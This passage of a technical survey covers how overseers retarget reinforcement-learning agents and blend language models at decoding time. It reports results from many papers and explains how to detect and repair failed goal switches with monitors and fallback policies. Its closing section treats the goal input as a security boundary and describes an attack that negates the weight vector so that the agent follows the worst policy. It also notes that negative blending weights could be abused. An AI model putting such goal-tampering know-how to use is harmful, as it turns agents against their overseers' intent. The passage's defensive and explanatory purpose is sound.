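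| Body | Averaging | GPI | Conditional network | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point that moves in a plane | Poor | Misses the shared target | Good | Good |
| Arm with 5 joints | Mostly one-sided targets | Mostly one-sided targets | Reaches for the shared target | Best |
| Jumping ball | Poor | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds |
| Ant with 8 controlled joints | Poor | Nearly always succeeds | Poor | Nearly always succeeds |

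GPI's results depended noticeably on the temperature, which may explain why it succeeded with the ant and failed with the arm. When the ant had two separate targets and no shared one, averaging often left it stuck between them. Divergence correction did as well as GPI on this task, so it also worked when the correction had to be large.

Divergence correction and the conditional network are both meant to give the exact values. The conditional network needs both rewards for every recorded move, as does GPI to learn successor features, but the correction can be learned from the two finished policies and recorded moves without rewards. This would suit an overseer who receives two trained policies but cannot score one policy's moves on the other's task.

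### More than two policies

The same formula covers any number of policies. The average becomes Σ wᵢQᵢ, and the equation for K contains the product of all the policies, each raised to the power of its weight. Learning K is the difficult part. Besides the state and action, K depends on one number, b, when there are two policies, and on nine independent weights when there are ten. With ten, the program has to learn how all the policies will interact for every mixture an overseer might choose.

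Hunt and colleagues learned a separate correction for each pair of policies, so ten policies need 45 corrections. Adding these up does not give the right correction for three or more policies, because the equation is not linear. They suggest that GPI may be more practical for combining many policies. Ordinary GPI also accepts negative weights, while the theorem for divergence correction requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An overseer who wants to use divergence correction to make the agent avoid something therefore has to train a policy for avoiding it first.

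A simpler version learns K only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other mixtures, so at b = 0.9 it uses 36% of the equal-weight correction. This rule would be exact if the policies were Gaussian with equal variance and K did not depend on the action. Neither condition holds in general, but the simpler version did almost as well as the full one in every continuous task except the one with the moving point. In that task, using the GPI value as a lower bound fixed most of the problem.

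### Goals that call for randomness

All these methods use randomness to learn and combine policies, but some goals themselves require random behavior. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to end up in A and B equally often. A deterministic policy in the five-state world ends in the same room every time, so it can't do this. A reward that makes A and B equally good allows an even split, but it also allows the agent to go to A every time.

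Goals of this kind, called general utilities, depend on the whole pattern of the agent's visits rather than on a sum of rewards for individual moves. Examples include exploring as evenly as possible and matching the spread of behavior in a set of recordings. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the forward-backward method to cover them.

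The ordinary method tends to return deterministic policies. The new method trains an entropy-regularized policy for each z, and the length of z controls how random the policy is. The policy is uniform at length 0 and becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, if training is exact, then for any differentiable general utility this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one.

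The theorem does not identify that z, so the agent searches for it without further training. It draws 1,024 candidates, estimates the visits that each candidate's policy would produce, scores those visits with the overseer's formula and uses the candidate with the best score. The search works better when a separate generative model, trained in advance, predicts the visits.

The test used a simple environment where the agent's first action decides where it stays. The table gives average scores over three runs, with both methods using the generative model.

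| Goal | Ordinary forward-backward | Soft forward-backward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Even exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust performance | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The score under a constraint varied so much between runs that it is a poor guide to how a single agent will perform. Without the generative model, the score was 0, so the search depends heavily on good predictions of where each policy will take the agent.

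With simulated bodies such as a walker and a cheetah, the soft method roughly matched the ordinary one on standard rewards when the randomness was low, and did better with the quadruped. It was much better at imitating a random expert when the score counted both states and actions. For the walker, the mismatch with the expert fell from 9.40 to 1.48. When the score counted only states, the mismatch barely changed, from 5.35 to 5.25, so nearly all of the improvement came from more varied actions.

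## Changing a language model's objective while it generates text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *ShiQ* (2025) treats this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An overseer might want the model to be more cautious with one user and briefer with another. Q-averaging has a close counterpart for language models, because developers often train them with a penalty that plays the same role as the entropy bonus.

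### The solution of penalized preference training

Preference training starts from a reference model that already writes fluent text. A reward model, usually fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, scores each response. Training then raises the score while penalizing departures from the reference. For a prompt x and complete responses y, the trained model π maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

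KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is too large, the model hardly changes. If it is too small, the model may exploit flaws in the reward and lose its fluency. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

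Solving for r also shows that a trained model contains its own reward. Apart from a constant for each prompt, r is β · log(π*/π_ref). If the overseer has one model for each of two rewards, trained with the same reference and the same β, the best model for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is therefore proportional to

π_ref^(1 − w₁ − w₂) · π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂

The overseer can combine the models by weighting their log-probabilities. For example, if there are only two possible words, one model might give them probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.3, 0.7). With weights of 1/2 each, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.374, and dividing by their sum gives (0.567, 0.433). The reference has no effect because the weights add up to 1. For both rewards at full strength, the weights are 1 and 1. If the reference gives (0.5, 0.5), the result is then (0.632, 0.368).

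### Whole texts and single words

The formula is exact for complete responses, provided each model is optimal for its own reward. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no program can compute. In practice, the program applies the formula one token at a time, normalizing over the possible next tokens.

This shortcut doesn't account for differences between the models' predictions for later words. Suppose each response has two words, and the probabilities for the first word are the same as before. After the first option, one model gives the two possible second words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After the second option, the models' probabilities are identical. The exact formula multiplies the first option's 0.490 by √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, which gives 0.294, and leaves the second option at 0.374. The exact blend therefore starts with the first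 option 44% of the time, while the word-by-word blend does so 57% of the time. Divergence correction would have to learn the factor of 0.6 that the word-by-word blend omits.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap between word-by-word sampling and the exact formula by reweighting word-by-word samples of 96-token responses to match the formula. The gap widened as the number of models rose from two to eight, but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the exact version was further than the word-by-word version from a model trained on the combined reward, so sampling word by word was not what limited performance. The estimate for eight models is rough, because at the higher of the two blending strengths 64 samples carried about as much information as seven. The gap could also grow in longer responses.

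### Realignment and multi-objective decoding

Two methods from 2024 apply the formula in practice. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to change β after training. Dividing β by λ has the same effect as multiplying the reward by λ, so the new log-probabilities are λ times those of the trained model plus (1 − λ) times those of the reference model, up to normalization. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and larger values extrapolate beyond the trained model. For example, if the reference model gives two options probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the trained model gives them (0.8, 0.2), then λ = 2 gives (0.94, 0.06) after normalization.

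The team compared this with retraining a summarization model at each β. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, and its verdicts on the blended models largely matched those on the retrained models, even at λ well above 1. Both sets of results showed that the original β had been too large. In other tests, high values of λ damaged the text. At λ = 5, a model told to rewrite a list of arguments as prose copied them word for word and became partly incoherent.

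Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each token. Liu and colleagues suggest using the blend to find a good β and then retraining once. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the blend, which also removes the extra time and memory but requires another round of training.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined models trained for different rewards. With three equally weighted objectives, their method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. Against models retrained for each set of weights, it generally did better at summarization but worse at balancing harmlessness with humor. They also combined three models with different specialties:

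| Model or blend | Reasoning | Math | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General-quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With equal weights, the blend was worse at coding than any of the three models alone, so an overseer can't assume a blend's abilities lie between those of the models in it. Negative weights also work, so someone could abuse the method.

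Shi and colleagues also bound the loss when the component models are imperfect. The bound grows in proportion to the largest error in any model's log-probability for a complete response. These errors can add up over tokens, so the guarantee is weak for long texts. For example, an error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens.

### Guiding a frozen model with a smaller one

Tuning a large model separately for each objective takes a lot of compute. Value-guided decoding leaves the large model unchanged and adds a score from a smaller model to the log-probability of each candidate token. A reward model trained on complete responses scores unfinished text poorly, so the smaller model should instead estimate a value, the expected reward over all the ways the text might continue.

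*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticizes earlier value models because they are trained to predict, from each partial text, the reward of the one response that followed it. This target is right on average over many continuations, but it is noisy because most partial texts occur only once in the data. The paper's method requires only that the predictions along a response, taken together, match its reward. The paper reports that this improves the value estimates.

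*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one small model to score tokens for any mixture of objectives. The model takes the objectives' weights as input, and training draws these weights at random, much as AMOR does for robots. An earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate scoring model for each objective, and these models can conflict when the overseer combines them. In one test, scoring models with 1.1 billion parameters guided a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Hypervolume measures the range of reward combinations a method can reach, and the match score is the average of the weights times the rewards.

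| Method | Scoring models | Hypervolume | Match score | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding with small models | 3 | 42.9 | 0.92 | 115 |
| GenARM | 3 | 44.4 | 0.93 | 95 |
| PARM | 1 | 82.1 | 1.42 | 76 |

A scoring model of 7 billion parameters could also guide a model of 65 billion, achieving a hypervolume of 121.7, compared with 114.8 for GenARM. Lin and colleagues did not retrain the 65-billion-parameter model, so the test doesn't show how much performance is lost by guiding the model instead of retraining it.

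Later work changes how the overseer states the goal. *UniARM* (2026) encodes a written description of each objective and mixes the encodings according to the weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates the trade-off between reward and cost from a safety constraint, so the overseer doesn't have to tune it by hand.

Other methods generate several candidates and keep the best. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a scoring model picks among possible next steps, which shifts the balance between objectives without further training. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that this approach works only if the base model produces a good candidate.

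### Successor features for text

Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) were the first to use successor features with a language model, in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*. Each goal is to avoid a kind of text, such as threats or insults. The reward is −1 if the finished text is undesirable and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so ψ · w estimates the negative of the probability that the text will be undesirable. The method then caps each token's probability at 1 + ψ · w, so a token with a value of −0.7 can have a probability of at most 0.3.

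Two small networks supply the features and successor features, and the large model stays unchanged. To make the model avoid a new kind of content, the overseer labels examples and fits another w by linear regression. When several goals apply, the program uses the lowest of their values instead of the average. For example, if a token's values are −0.9 for threats and 0 for insults, the average would allow a probability of 0.55, while the lowest value allows only 0.1.

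For each prompt, the team generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. On GPT-2, the average of these scores fell from 0.66 to 0.35. An earlier method reached 0.30, but had to train a separate network for each of the seven goals. The text also became less predictable to another language model, a sign of lower fluency. On an instruction-following model of 6 billion parameters, successor features reduced toxicity from 0.69 to 0.34, while prompting the model to avoid toxic content reduced it only to 0.56.

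This comparison with prompting is weak evidence about current models, which probably follow such instructions much better. The same automated classifier supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the method may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. The successor features describe only the model's usual way of continuing text, so GPI has no library of policies to choose from.

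Two more recent proposals work with language directly. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a "language successor model" to predict an agent's future as a short written description. A language model then has to read and judge the description, because there is no vector that an overseer could multiply by new weights. *REAR* (2026) compares a model's probabilities with and without a written preference in the prompt, and treats the difference as a reward that it can strengthen or weaken when choosing among responses.

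### Fitting the weights to a new reward

In most of these methods, the overseer chooses the weights. Hamidieh and colleagues infer them from a new reward function, using log(πₖ/π_ref) for each stored model as a feature:

1. Collect several responses to each of about 100 prompts, and score them with the new reward.
2. Compute every stored model's log-ratio for every response.
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios, because a constant for each prompt does not affect the best model.
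4. Find the weights by least squares, and use them to blend the models.

If β times the weighted sum of log-ratios is within ε of the new reward on every response, the exact blend scores at most 2ε below the optimum on the penalized objective. The bound has no factor of 1 / (1 − γ) because a whole response counts as one action.

The team then trained models on the new rewards to see how well the blends had predicted the results of retraining. Most of the models had 0.6 billion parameters. When the new reward combined the outputs of existing reward models, the blends typically recovered 78% to 108% of the gain from retraining. On math problems with three different weightings of correctness and brevity, the blends' accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained model's, and their average length was within 15 tokens. The best single model differed from the retrained model by as much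 as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

For simple computed rewards such as readability, blends of many models changed the text too little. This is because the models' changes partly cancel when averaged, while this kind of retraining produces a change of about the same size whatever the reward. After the team scaled the blends up to compensate, the blends typically recovered 83% to 100% of the gain. On nine of these rewards, the blends had the same median error as a second training run with a different random seed, although the second run was closer on six of the nine.

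Matching the reward does not guarantee matching the behavior. When the stored models had learned from fixed pairs of responses instead of their own attempts, the blend was closer than the reference to the retrained model on only 13 of 32 rewards. Rewards that were not combinations of the old ones were harder still. In 18 of 50 such cases, the blend recovered less than half the gain and was no closer to the retrained model than the reference was.

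A blend of k models has to run all k for every token, and usually the reference model too. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this matters less for previewing a reward than for deploying a model. A preview could be especially useful when the reward takes a lot of compute. In one test, a blend of models trained with small reward models matched the gain from training with a larger reward model.

### From single responses to agents

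An overseer of a language-model agent can use these methods to adjust trade-offs for each user or request, and to try out a reward before training a model on it. The methods require access to the models' token probabilities, and blending also requires the models to share a vocabulary.

In a test of tool use, Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model trained to make correct tool calls with one trained to keep its reasoning short. The blend achieved the full gain from retraining at three of four weightings, though at the two highest weights on brevity its reasoning was shorter than the retrained model's. The test scored each response by comparing its tool calls with a reference answer.

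A long task depends on many such calls. If all 100 calls in a task have to be right, an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time, while one that gets each call right 99.9% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. A test with 256 prompts, like this one, could easily miss the difference between those two agents.

The formula also becomes less exact. Like van Niekerk and colleagues' exact composition, it requires deterministic dynamics, but search results and error messages come from outside the model. As with a GPI agent, the overseer has to test the blend itself, in this case on complete tasks with real or realistically simulated tools.

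## Recognizing goals the agent cannot serve

A retargeted agent acts on whatever weight vector it receives, even if it cannot serve the intended goal well. The overseer has to look for signs of a problem, which depend on its cause.

### Rewards outside the feature span

Suppose the five-state agent has stored policies for A, B and C. The overseer wants food and water equally, but entering the corridor M now gives a reward of −1. No weight vector can express this penalty, because M's features are (0, 0). Least squares therefore still returns (½, ½), and the agent still values the trip to C at 0.675. It goes through M and earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.325, although entering A or B would have earned 0.5.

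An agent with only the policies for A and B would have earned the 0.5. It undervalues the corridor because both of its policies turn back there, and this error happens to cancel out the missing penalty. Adding a policy to the library never lowers the return that GPI guarantees, but the guarantee covers only the reward that w expresses. Here, adding the third policy lowers the agent's actual return by 0.825.

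The problem is hard to see in the average error of the fit. If M is one labelled sample in a hundred, the mean squared error is only 0.01, but the largest error is 1, twice the best return the agent could have earned. The bound for arbitrary rewards uses this largest error. If the labelled samples don't include M, both errors are zero.

Collecting more rewards does not help, because the methods that infer w during interaction fit the same features. Bagot and colleagues model any difference between the reward and the features' prediction as random noise. In ZOL, the search method of Asadulaev and colleagues, the estimate of how often a policy visits a state depends on that state's learned features. If those features are zero at M, the estimate for M is the same for every candidate vector, so the penalty there cannot influence the search. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*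 (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the extreme case, a reward can have no component along the features. Its weight vector is then zero and gives the agent no information about the task.

The damage is often much milder, as in the 2018 test where Barreto and colleagues gave different rewards to two types of objects that the agent's features could not tell apart. The agent had four base tasks for four types of objects, but one task added nothing because its reward was the sum of the rewards for two others.

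This is probably because the agent could still get most of the goal right. If one of the merged types is worth 1, the other is worth −1 and the agent meets both equally often, the best common weight is 0. The agent then ignores both types and loses some reward, but still handles the other two types correctly. In the five-state world, the missing penalty lies on the route that looks best, so leaving it out reverses the main decision. The overseer therefore needs to know where the fit is wrong as well as by how much.

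The permanent fix is to add a feature that marks M. The stored policies don't need to change, but the agent has to learn how often each one enters M. With a weight of −1 on that feature, the agent values the corridor at −0.325 and enters A or B. Until the feature is in place, the overseer can use a vector that misstates the reward but produces the right behavior. With (0.7, 0.3), for example, the agent values A at 0.7 and the corridor at 0.675, so it enters A and earns 0.5.

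### Moves missing from the training data

An agent's value for a move depends on its estimate for the best next action, and if the data contain no example of that action, nothing corrects the estimate. Suppose an agent learns the five-state world from recordings that include every move except the one from M back to S, and its network outputs a value of 2 for this move when only food counts. The estimate for going from S to M then becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for entering A, so the agent walks back and forth between S and M and earns nothing.

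*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports this kind of overestimation in forward-backward agents. In a maze, the predicted values rose as the training data became smaller or less varied, while the actual returns stayed low. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the maze recordings. The remaining moves were enough to learn routes to two targets, but the agent reached neither.

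The sign that an agent cannot serve a goal is a high predicted value combined with a low return. Simple arithmetic shows that some predictions are impossible. In the five-state world, no episode can return more than 1 when only food counts, so an estimate of 1.8 must be wrong.

During pretraining, Jeen's remedy adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the data, for every goal at once. With 100,000 recorded moves per dataset, this raised the average score from 99 to 148. A variant that lowers predicted visits instead of values scored 136. With the full datasets, the average scores were 256 without a penalty and 267 and 271 with the two versions, so the penalty did not reduce performance when data were plentiful.

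However, the penalty cannot supply information that the dataset lacks. On small datasets of random movement, all the pretrained agents did poorly. On narrow datasets collected for a single task, the ordinary forward-backward agent scored 10% as much as an agent trained for that task, and the better of the two penalized versions scored about two thirds as much. The overseer also has to choose the penalty before pretraining, so the penalty cannot fix a goal change that has already failed.

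Unreliable sensors cause a related failure, even when the recordings cover everything. The agent may misjudge which state it is in, or misread the labelled states and compute the wrong weight vector. Jeen added noise to the observations or blanked out a fifth of them, and in five of six tests the ordinary agent scored less than half as much as one with full information. Giving the agent a memory of the last 32 steps helped, and with the quadruped it brought the agent close to the full-information score.

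### Changes in the dynamics

Stored successor features become wrong when the dynamics change, as when the door between S and A is bricked up. If only food counts, the agent still values going from S to A at 1, so it walks into the wall at every step and earns nothing, although going through M to C would earn 0.675. The problem shows up in the features the agent collects, which are (0, 0) where it predicted (1, 0), but not in the fit of w.

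The worst-case loss from changed dynamics grows very quickly with the horizon. The bound in *Robust Successor Features* has terms proportional to 1 / (1 − γ)² and 1 / (1 − γ)³. Suppose the library contains an exact policy for the goal (½, ½), but each move now has a 0.5% chance of leading to a different state than it would have before the change. With γ at 0.9, the two terms are 1.5 and 13.5, although no return for this goal exceeds 0.75. The larger term depends on the stored policy whose training dynamics differ most from the current ones, because GPI might follow any policy in the library.

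The same paper trains a network that takes both the goal and a description of the dynamics as input. The world was a 3 × 4 grid with one good exit, one bad exit, a penalty for each step and a chance of slipping sideways. The agent trained on four combinations of slip chance and step penalty and was then tested on 620. It chose the best action in 93.6% of cases, with an average value error of 0.063. A universal successor features agent trained on the same four combinations but without the dynamics input reached 86.7%, with an error of 0.131.

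In this test, the agent received the true slip probability and step cost, so the result shows that it could adapt to a known change but not that it could detect one. The test also shows that value errors are an imperfect guide to behavior. A version trained with varied dynamics but only one step cost had the largest value error, 0.263, yet it chose the best action in 91.3% of cases. Errors that shift all the values in a state by the same amount do not change which action the agent chooses.

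A memory of recent steps can sometimes replace an explicit description. Jeen trained agents on recordings of simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal mass and damping, then tested them at normal and double values. The agent without memory matched a reference agent on two of the three bodies at normal values, which lie inside the training range, but fell short on all three at double values. The agent with memory did at least about as well as the one without in every case, and its advantage was clearest outside the training range.

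### Goals that are not sums of rewards

GPI ranks policies by their expected sum of discounted rewards, so it rates two policies with the same successor features equally for every w. Suppose S also has a door to a room where the agent finds two units of food half the time and nothing otherwise. Entering that room has successor features of (1, 0), the same as entering A. An overseer who needs the agent to find food almost every time cannot express this with weights on food and water.

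An extra feature that equals 1 when an episode ends without food also helps here. Its successor feature is 0.5 for the risky room and 0 for A, and any negative weight on it makes the agent prefer A. But if the overseer requires failures to stay below 5%, no particular weight guarantees this, so the overseer has to adjust the weight and count failures in trials.

Ordered tasks cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can collect both food and water in one episode, one step apart. Collecting food first gives totals of (1, 0.9), and collecting water first gives (0.9, 1). The overseer wants both, food first, and assigns no value to the reverse order. The weights (1, −0.9) make the reverse order worth 0 and the correct order worth 0.19, but they also make food alone worth 1, so the agent skips the water. Any other weights that make the reverse order worth 0 and the correct order worth more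 than 0 are positive multiples of (1, −0.9), so they fail in the same way.

The designer can solve this by making the state record whether the agent has eaten and adding a feature for drinking after eating, but must do both before the agent learns its successor features. If the designer hasn't, a second learner can choose new weights as the agent acts, as in the option keyboard, but that learner needs training for the task.

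The overseer can recognize a goal of this kind by trying to label single moves. If the right score for a move depends on earlier events that the state does not record, the goal is not a sum of rewards for moves. The overseer can also compare two complete episodes with the same feature totals. If the overseer clearly prefers one, the weights cannot express that preference.

### Teams of agents

The GPI guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent changes its behavior. In a team, each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and a new goal changes their behavior too. A common approach still lets each agent apply GPI separately to its own stored policies. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, proved that the team can then do worse than if it had followed a stored joint policy.

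In the example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 in each of two stages. Each agent's reward depends on its own choice, but the second stage depends on whether their first choices matched.

| Stage | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, after equal choices | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, after different choices | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

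In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 starts with 0 and agent 2 with 1, and then both choose 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. Separate recombination goes like this:

1. Agent 1's stored values assume that agent 2 starts with 1. Choosing 0 is then worth 33 + 101 = 134 and choosing 1 is worth 48 + 36 = 84, so agent 1 chooses 0.
2. Agent 2's stored values assume that agent 1 starts with 0. Choosing 0 is then worth 56 + 119 = 175 and choosing 1 is worth 94 + 59 = 153, so agent 2 also chooses 0.
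3. The choices are equal, so agent 1 never gets the chance to earn 101. The agents take the best remaining rewards, 60 and 119, and the team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268.

Agent 1's estimate was correct for a teammate that behaved as before, but agent 2 had changed its behavior. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the result can be worse than every stored policy. This is true, although the example does not show it, because the other stored policy earns only 213. If the library contains only the better policy, both agents make the same choices, and the result of 268 is less than that policy would have earned.

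A central controller that applies GPI to pairs of actions finds the best solution here, in which both agents start with 1 and earn 321 in total. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, and Zhao and Li could not enumerate them for four or more agents in their grid tests.

The recommended safe default is a synchronized rule, under which the whole team switches in each state to the stored joint policy with the highest value. Each agent's teammates then act as its values assume, so the usual proof applies and the team does at least as well as every stored joint policy. However, the team can only take joint actions that some stored policy would take, so the rule is a poor fit for goals that differ between agents. Agents can safely recombine policies separately if none affects another's movement or rewards, because each then faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

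Zhao and Li also trained a third option, a selector that uses the whole team's state to choose which stored policy each agent follows. They compared the rules in a 5 × 5 grid where two agents competed for the same area. When both headed for the same cell, they collided with a set probability, and any agent blocked by a collision lost 2 points.

| Collision probability | Synchronized | Separate | Learned selector | Retrained for the goal |
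|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

With five agents and certain collisions, separate recombination fell to −37.0, compared with 47.3 for the synchronized rule and 66.3 for the selector. The selector had an advantage because it learned from rewards that included the collision penalty, while the features used by the two fixed rules omitted it.

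The same omission can make the synchronized rule fail, because its guarantee also depends on correct values. When Zhao and Li added a joint policy that sent both agents to the contested spot, the synchronized team's score rose from 31.5 to 38.7 without collisions. When collisions were certain, it fell from 31.2 to 7.1, because the team's values did not include the penalty and it kept choosing the new policy. As in the corridor example, adding a policy made the result worse because a cost lay outside the feature span.

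The largest test simulated traffic signals at 196 intersections in Manhattan. The features were queue length, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed. In one task all intersections shared the same weights, and in the other each had its own.

| Rule | Shared weights: return | Trips completed | Wait (s) | Own weights: return | Trips completed | Wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
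| Synchronized | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Separate | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Learned selector | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

After 200 episodes of training on this network, the selector clearly outperformed the two fixed rules. The fixed rules performed nearly equally, so separate recombination did not collapse here as it did in the grid, even though each intersection affects its neighbors. The traffic experiments did not include agents retrained for each goal, so they do not show how much performance the selector loses relative to retraining.

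### Testing a switch

These failures leave different traces, so an overseer needs more than one test:

1. After checking the largest and average errors of the fit, run the retargeted agent in a simulator, label the moves it makes with the true reward, and check the fit again on those moves. This reveals a cost like the one for M even if M was missing from the original samples.
2. Compare several value estimates. Networks that start from different random parameters and learn from the same data should agree where the data determine the answer, and they often disagree where they have to guess. Agreement does not rule out a missing feature or a change in the dynamics, because all the networks share the same features and the same old recordings.
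3. Run trials and compare three numbers: the return the agent predicted, the discounted sum of φ · w it collected, and the true return.
4. Choose a fallback policy before the agent goes live, and decide what result will trigger it.

The three numbers in the third test help locate the fault. If the agent collects less φ · w than it predicted, its stored predictions are wrong. If it collects what it predicted but the true return is lower, the features do not represent the goal accurately.

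| Example | Predicted return | φ · w collected | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for entering M | 0.675 | 0.675 | −0.325 |
| Bad guess for an unseen move | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bricked-up door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents recombining separately | 309 | 268 | 268 |

Collecting more reward than predicted is not a concern, since a GPI agent can outperform its stored policies. The overseer can look up the trial's moves in the training recordings to tell a gap in the data from a change in the dynamics. If a move is missing, the prediction was a guess, but if it was recorded with a different outcome, the dynamics have changed. For goals that are not sums of rewards, the overseer has to score complete episodes and look at the spread of the scores, because the risky room and room A have the same average.

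To find a fallback, the overseer can run each stored policy on its own in the same trials and measure its true return. With the penalty for M, the return is 0.5 for the policies for A and B and −0.325 for the policy for C. Using the policy with the best measured return restores the guarantee that the agent does no worse than any stored policy, apart from sampling error. If the true reward is still visible after deployment, a monitor can compare it with φ · w at every step. The first time the agent entered M, the monitor would detect a reward of −1 instead of the predicted 0 and could switch to the fallback, but this is too late if a single bad move can do lasting damage.

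### Repairing a failed switch

A switch can fail even when the agent has the right behavior. With the cost for M, the agent has a policy that earns 0.5, but the inferred vector selects another one. Sikchi and colleagues asked whether pretrained agents generally contain better policies than the ones that task inference finds. They developed two methods that start from the inferred vector and use true rewards from new interaction to search for a better one, without changing the pretrained networks.

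LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) randomly samples several vectors around the current one and runs the policy for each from the same starting state. It scores each run by adding its true rewards over a fixed number of steps, usually 100 or 250, to the pretrained estimate of the rewards that would follow. It then compares each score with the average of the others and moves the current vector toward those that scored better.

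In the corridor example, suppose the current weight on food is 0.5 and LoLA tries 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with the rest of the weight on water. With each of the first three weights, the agent goes through M and earns −0.325. With 0.7, it goes to A and earns 0.5, which is 0.825 more than the average of the other three. The first three each score 0.275 less than the average of the other three, but their effects on the update cancel because they are evenly spaced around 0.5. The current weight on food therefore moves toward 0.7. Repeating this takes it past 0.675, where the agent starts entering A.

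ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation) keeps the pretrained value estimates and trains a small network to predict the part of the return that φ · w misses. In the corridor example, that part would be the expected penalty for entering M. ReLA then adjusts the vector to increase the sum of the pretrained estimate and the small network's prediction. This search is easier than retraining the policy because the vector has hundreds of numbers and the policy network has millions.

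Sikchi and colleagues tested LoLA and ReLA on 64 tasks with four kinds of pretrained agents. Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved returns by about 10% on the simpler control tasks and about 40% on the humanoid. With up to 300 episodes, the two methods improved returns by 10% to 30% on the control tasks and 40% to 50% on the humanoid. LoLA's average performance rose steadily in every setting. ReLA's often fell at first, mostly because of one navigation environment, but not on the humanoid.

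LoLA's advantage comes partly from resetting the environment to any state the agent has visited, which lets it compare vectors fairly. Such resets are easy in a simulator but seldom possible with a physical robot. An overseer with a good simulator can run LoLA there and transfer the improved vector. Without one, ReLA is more realistic, though the overseer has to tolerate an initial drop.

Both methods did better than updating the whole policy. On the humanoid, agents that kept training their full policies lost their abilities within a few steps and did not recover quickly. Jeen had similar trouble when training forward-backward agents further. After 250,000 steps of new interaction, no method consistently did better than it had at the start.

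The search must use the true reward. When Sikchi and colleagues optimized the vector for the reconstructed reward φ · w during new interaction with the environment, performance sometimes dropped below the starting level. They suspect that the reconstruction became less accurate in states the training data did not cover. Optimizing for the true reward gave consistently better results.

Searching for a better vector can only find behavior the agent already has. If no stored policy collects water only after food, for example, the search cannot create one. When the returns stop improving but are still too low, the overseer has to collect the missing data, add the missing feature or train a policy for the goal.

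## Deciding who may set the goal: misuse, limits and the agent's incentives

The tests and repairs described so far assume that the overseer writes the weight vector w. The agent cannot check this and acts on whatever vector it receives. Anyone who can write to the goal input controls what the agent does, so that input is a security boundary.

### Reversing a goal

The simplest attack is to replace w with −w. A policy's value is ψ(s, a) · w, and ψ does not depend on w, so the change negates every policy's value and the best policy for −w is the worst possible policy for w.

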